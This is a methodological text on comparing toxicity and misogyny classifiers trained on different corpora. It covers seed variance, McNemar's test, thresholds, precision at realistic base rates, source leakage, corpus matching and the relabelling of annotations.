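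The runs disagreed more about some groups than others. The ToxiGen runs disagreed on about 35% of texts hostile to LGBTQ people and 30% of those hostile to women or men. The Jigsaw runs disagreed more than twice as often on racist texts as on texts hostile to women or men. Gomez and colleagues regard this as discrimination because some groups are more exposed to arbitrary decisions than others. But the texts were not matched across groups, so those about some groups may simply have been harder to classify. Runs disagreed more on texts that human annotators had labelled differently, but they also disagreed on some that every annotator had labelled the same way.

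The 8.4% is a useful baseline for comparing corpora. If two classifiers trained on different corpora disagree on 8% of sentences, retraining one of them might have produced as much disagreement. The baseline should be measured on the probe itself, because the ToxiGen runs disagreed less on ToxiGen's test set (6.8%) than on the other three corpora (8.0% to 8.7%).

Measures of bias can vary even more between training runs than accuracy does. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared false-positive rates and the share of toxic texts caught between texts that mention religion and texts that do not, and used the larger gap as its measure of bias. When one large model was retrained on HateXplain with different seeds, its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but the gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. On the much larger Jigsaw corpus, the gap varied by at most about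 0.05. Training only once on each of two equally biased corpora could therefore make one look nearly three times as biased as the other.

A test that ranks runs by false-positive rate needs at least four runs per corpus to give a result below the usual 5% level, and four are enough only if the two groups do not overlap at all. If the corpus made no difference, every ranking would be equally likely. The chance that all the runs from one corpus rank above all the runs from the other would then be 2 in 20 (10%) with three runs per corpus, 2 in 70 (3%) with four, and 2 in 252 (0.8%) with five. By the same arithmetic, a researcher would need at least four corpora built by keyword search and four built without it to link false positives to keyword sampling in this way.

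### Comparing two classifiers sentence by sentence

Because both classifiers label the same probe, a researcher can compare their decisions in pairs. In an invented example, classifiers A and B label 200 harmless sentences. A flags 50 of them and B flags 20:

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 12 | 38 |
| A passes | 8 | 142 |

The 154 sentences on which they agree do not show which classifier flags more. If both were equally prone to false positives, the other 46 would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

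(38 − 8)² / (38 + 8) = 900/46 ≈ 19.6

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one of 19.6 or more about once in 100,000. A's false-positive rate is 15 percentage points higher than B's, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 21 points.

This result applies only to the two trained classifiers. Training A with another seed might have given a false-positive rate of 12%, and the test cannot detect that, so it cannot replace repeated training when comparing corpora. The test also assumes that the sentences are independent. If the 200 sentences come from only 20 templates, a classifier that fails on one template may get all ten of its sentences wrong, and the evidence is weaker than 19.6 indicates. A researcher can account for both problems by repeatedly resampling whole templates and training runs and checking how much the gap varies.

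Two classifiers can make different errors and still have a McNemar's statistic of zero. Passos and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger version of BERTimbau, a Portuguese BERT, and tested them on 180 posts. Each version wrongly flagged 14 posts and missed 16, so McNemar's statistic is zero, although they could disagree on as many as 60 posts. It is better to publish the statistic with the counts of posts on which the classifiers disagree.

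### The threshold

A larger share of harmful texts in the training corpus raises a classifier's baseline score. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the classifier then flags more sentences about women, but also more about everything else.

F1 may barely change even when a different class balance in the training data makes a classifier flag more posts. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT on Wikipedia comments with different class balances and tested it on tweets. Its macro-F1 was almost the same with equal classes (0.896) as with ten normal comments for each toxic one (0.899), but the model trained on equal classes flagged more tweets of every kind.

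Several threshold rules are defensible. Using 0.5 for every classifier shows how each behaves as delivered, including the effect of its corpus's base rate. Choosing each threshold so that all the classifiers flag the same share of a common set of texts removes most of that effect and shows whether one still flags harmless sentences about women more than the others do. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares language models and classifiers as labellers of news comments under both kinds of rule, first with each labeller's own cutoff and then with one that flags as many comments as the human labels do. Reporting both results is best, because a gap that disappears under the second rule comes from a difference in how readily the classifiers flag text in general.

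A comparison should set the threshold on texts other than the probe. Half of a template set may be toxic by design, and a threshold that suits that mix may not suit other data. A platform may also need several cutoffs because, as *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out, moderation systems choose between allowing a post, flagging it, removing it and sending it to a person. A comparison should therefore fix and report the cutoff for each action.

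Researchers should report any other adjustment of the scores. Baldini and colleagues transformed BERT's scores after training to make its error rates more equal. This reduced the gap between Jigsaw comments that mention gender and those that do not from 0.10 to 0.05, with no change to the training data.

### Precision and the base rate

A threshold that works well on a balanced test can still produce mostly false alarms on a website. The test set of MISO-BR has 90 misogynistic posts and 90 others. The smaller BERTimbau caught 74 of the misogynistic posts (82.2%) and wrongly flagged 14 of the others (15.6%), so its precision was 74/88 = 0.84. If these two rates stay the same while the share π of misogynistic posts changes, then

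precision = 0.822π / (0.822π + 0.156(1 − π))

If 5% of 1,000 posts were misogynistic, the classifier would catch 41 of those 50 posts and wrongly flag 148 of the other 950. Its precision would be 41/189, or 0.22. If only 1% were misogynistic, precision would be 0.05, and about 19 of every 20 flags would be wrong. To keep a precision of 0.84 at a base rate of 5%, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 19, from 15.6% to about 0.8%.

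The precision of 0.22 is uncertain because the test set has only 90 harmless posts. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 10% to 24%, which corresponds to a precision of roughly 0.15 to 0.31. Ordinary posts may also be easier to classify than harmless posts found by searching for words linked to misogyny, so the false-positive rate could be lower on a real website, and precision higher.

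Precision and F1 depend on the base rate, so they are not comparable between test sets with different base rates. This problem also affected Ren and colleagues' attempt to separate the effects of dataset and language. False-positive and false-negative rates on one probe do not depend on its base rate. Researchers can still compare precision if they calculate it for every classifier at the same assumed base rate.

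### Texts that reveal their source

Passos and colleagues also doubt that their classifier's macro-F1 of 0.83 comes entirely from recognising misogyny. About 40% of the corpus comes from X, where they searched partly with lists of words linked to misogyny, and about 60% from OLID-BR, an existing corpus of offensive language in Portuguese. The posts from X are more often misogynistic. To balance the classes, the team added 81 harmless comments, all from OLID-BR. A classifier could therefore lower its error by learning to tell the two sources apart.

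They do not know how much of the score this explains, but they published the source of each post and suggest three checks:

- Test the classifier on the posts from each source separately.
- Train another classifier to predict the source from the text.
- Test separately on the posts whose labels were unanimous and those decided by majority.

The first check is the most informative, because a classifier gains nothing from recognising the source when all the posts come from the same one. The second shows only that the sources can be told apart, not that the misogyny classifier relies on the difference. The placeholder that replaced usernames is a related clue, and it is more common in misogynistic posts because people often address their attacks to someone. Passos and colleagues advise neutralising it in studies of language.

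Merging corpora can create the same problem. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) combines 13 corpora. In its version of a corpus on prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic, 97% of the 3,832 tweets are hateful, compared with only 10% in a corpus on sexism. A classifier trained on the merged corpus could learn to label tweets about China and the virus as hateful, even if every label in the training data is correct.

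### Matching corpora in size and balance

Researchers can remove two differences between corpora before training:

1. Find the largest number of harmful texts, and of harmless texts, that every corpus can supply.
2. Draw those numbers at random from each corpus.
3. Repeat the draw for every training run, so that the results do not depend on one lucky sample.
4. Compare the errors on the probe with those of classifiers trained on the full corpora.

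If a gap between two corpora shrinks after their size and class balance are matched, at least one of these factors contributed to it. Matching each factor separately shows which. Bokaei and colleagues matched both for most of their 14 languages, limiting the number of hateful texts to the smallest number found among the larger corpora. *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge* (2023) balanced the classes in six corpora but did not equalise their size. The large corpora supplied 10,000 texts each and the smallest supplied 964.

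The balance between hateful and other posts seems to matter more for accuracy than the size of the dataset. When Khurana and colleagues shrank the corpus of posts written to trick classifiers to about the size of the smallest of their six corpora, the results fell only slightly. When they instead reduced the share of hate to 10%, performance on other corpora clearly fell. That version also had far fewer hateful posts, so balance may not explain the whole drop. Comparisons of bias should still match datasets by size, because Baldini and colleagues found that adding Jigsaw comments kept reducing the gap between groups after accuracy had levelled off, although they found no such trend with HateXplain.

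Antypas and Camacho-Collados tested whether a varied corpus is better than a uniform one of the same size. For each model, they took the single corpus that gave the best average macro-F1 on 12 test sets, then drew an equally large sample from all the corpora. The mixed sample did better with every model, and they conclude that diversity helps even when size is controlled. But much of the advantage comes from the test set on prejudice against East Asians. The last two columns leave it out:

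| Model | Mixed sample | Best single corpus | Mixed, 11 test sets | Single, 11 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 68.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 62.4 |
| TimeLMs | 64.0 | 61.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| RoBERTa | 62.8 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 61.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

For two of the four models, the advantage disappears. The comparison also favours the mixed sample because that sample was balanced, while the single corpora had mostly harmless texts, and because it included training tweets from the same corpora as the test sets. All four models did better by 10 to 25 points with the mixed sample on 171 newly collected tweets, but only 20 of those tweets were hateful. Training on a balanced version of each single corpus would have shown how much of the difference came from balance.

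Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko came closer to changing only one factor. They trained BERT on Wikipedia comments from one group of topics at a time, keeping the numbers of toxic and normal comments fixed. BERT wrongly flagged many more normal tweets after training only on topics specific to Wikipedia than after training on other topics. This happened both with 3,000 toxic and 3,000 normal comments and with 3,000 toxic and 27,000 normal ones, so neither the size of the training set nor its balance of toxic and normal comments can explain the difference.

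### Changing only the labels

Matched corpora still have different labels. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the texts, researchers can take a sample from each corpus, have one group of annotators relabel all the texts under one definition, and train on both the old and the new labels. Suppose that the false-positive rates on a common probe are these:

| Training texts | Original labels | New labels |
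|---|---|---|
| From corpus A | 25% | 16% |
| From corpus B | 10% | 11% |

In this invented example, the gap between the corpora is 15 points with the original labels and 5 with the new ones, so about two-thirds of the gap comes from the labels. Relabelling can also change the share of harmful texts, as it did for Samory and colleagues, so the researchers should then match that share across the corpora again.

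This crossed design seems untried for misogyny corpora, but some experiments change only the labels. Zhou and colleagues did so for tweets in African-American English, and Binns and colleagues compared labels from men and women. In the cleanest example, *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 annotators label 3,000 tweets from the Davidson corpus. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five screen layouts, all with the same definitions. In one layout, annotators judged each tweet for hate speech and offensive language on a single screen. In another, they judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and then the same tweets for offensive language.

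The single-screen layout produced hate labels 26.8% of the time, and the other layout 33.5%. BERT classifiers trained on the five sets of labels, with ten seeds each, also differed in balanced accuracy on the combined test set, from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech and from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language. Using one definition is therefore not quite enough to make labels comparable, because the task layout also affects them.

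The effect on individual predictions is harder to judge because the published table gives no agreement figure for two runs on the same labels. For hate speech, classifiers trained on labels from different layouts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 to 0.84, but some of the disagreement may come from the random seeds. The majority labels from those layouts agreed less (0.48 to 0.60), so training probably averages out some of the annotators' noise.

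The probe also needs a single definition. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one stated view, from descriptive annotation, which records annotators' different beliefs. Prescriptive labels suit a test of whether classifiers apply a given definition, but a classifier may still have learned a different one. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a hate-speech classifier caught only 16% of the news comments that human annotators had labelled toxic. Many of its misses may be correct under the definition it learned.

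### Templates and real posts

Templates let researchers measure how much more often a classifier errs when a matched sentence names one group instead of another. But template makers leave out much of what makes real posts difficult, so that nobody disputes the labels. Three annotators labelled 816 posts for MISO-BR and disagreed on 129 (15.8%), mostly over quoted misogyny, irony, and insults that might or might not have to do with the target's sex. They split two to one on "Que mulher besta!!" (roughly "What a stupid woman!!"). HateCheck leaves out disputed sentences, so a classifier can do well on it without handling such cases.

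The labels on real posts are not always certain. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), which relabels three corpora of toxic text, found that the same text can get different labels in different contexts. Other labels are wrong. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which compares GPT-4 and two moderation services on 1,592 comments from German newspaper websites, found that a comment calling someone a pig was not labeled as hate, although it should have been under the corpus's own rules. Hartmann and colleagues inspected the errors of five commercial services and judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives were hate, and that 7% to 12% of the supposed false negatives were not.

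Dropping every disputed post would make the labels more reliable, but Passos and colleagues warn that the remaining misogyny would be more explicit and easier to detect. Their solution is to keep the disputed posts and mark them, so other researchers can report results for disputed and undisputed posts separately.

A comparison of corpora needs to test classifiers on both templates and real posts. Templates can show whether changing "man" to "woman" raises a score, and real posts can show how often harmless remarks about women get flagged. If a gap appears only on the templates, the classifier may have learned a shortcut based on gender words that the other words in real posts usually outweigh. If it appears only on real posts, the cause may be dialect, topic or the posts' labels rather than the gender words.
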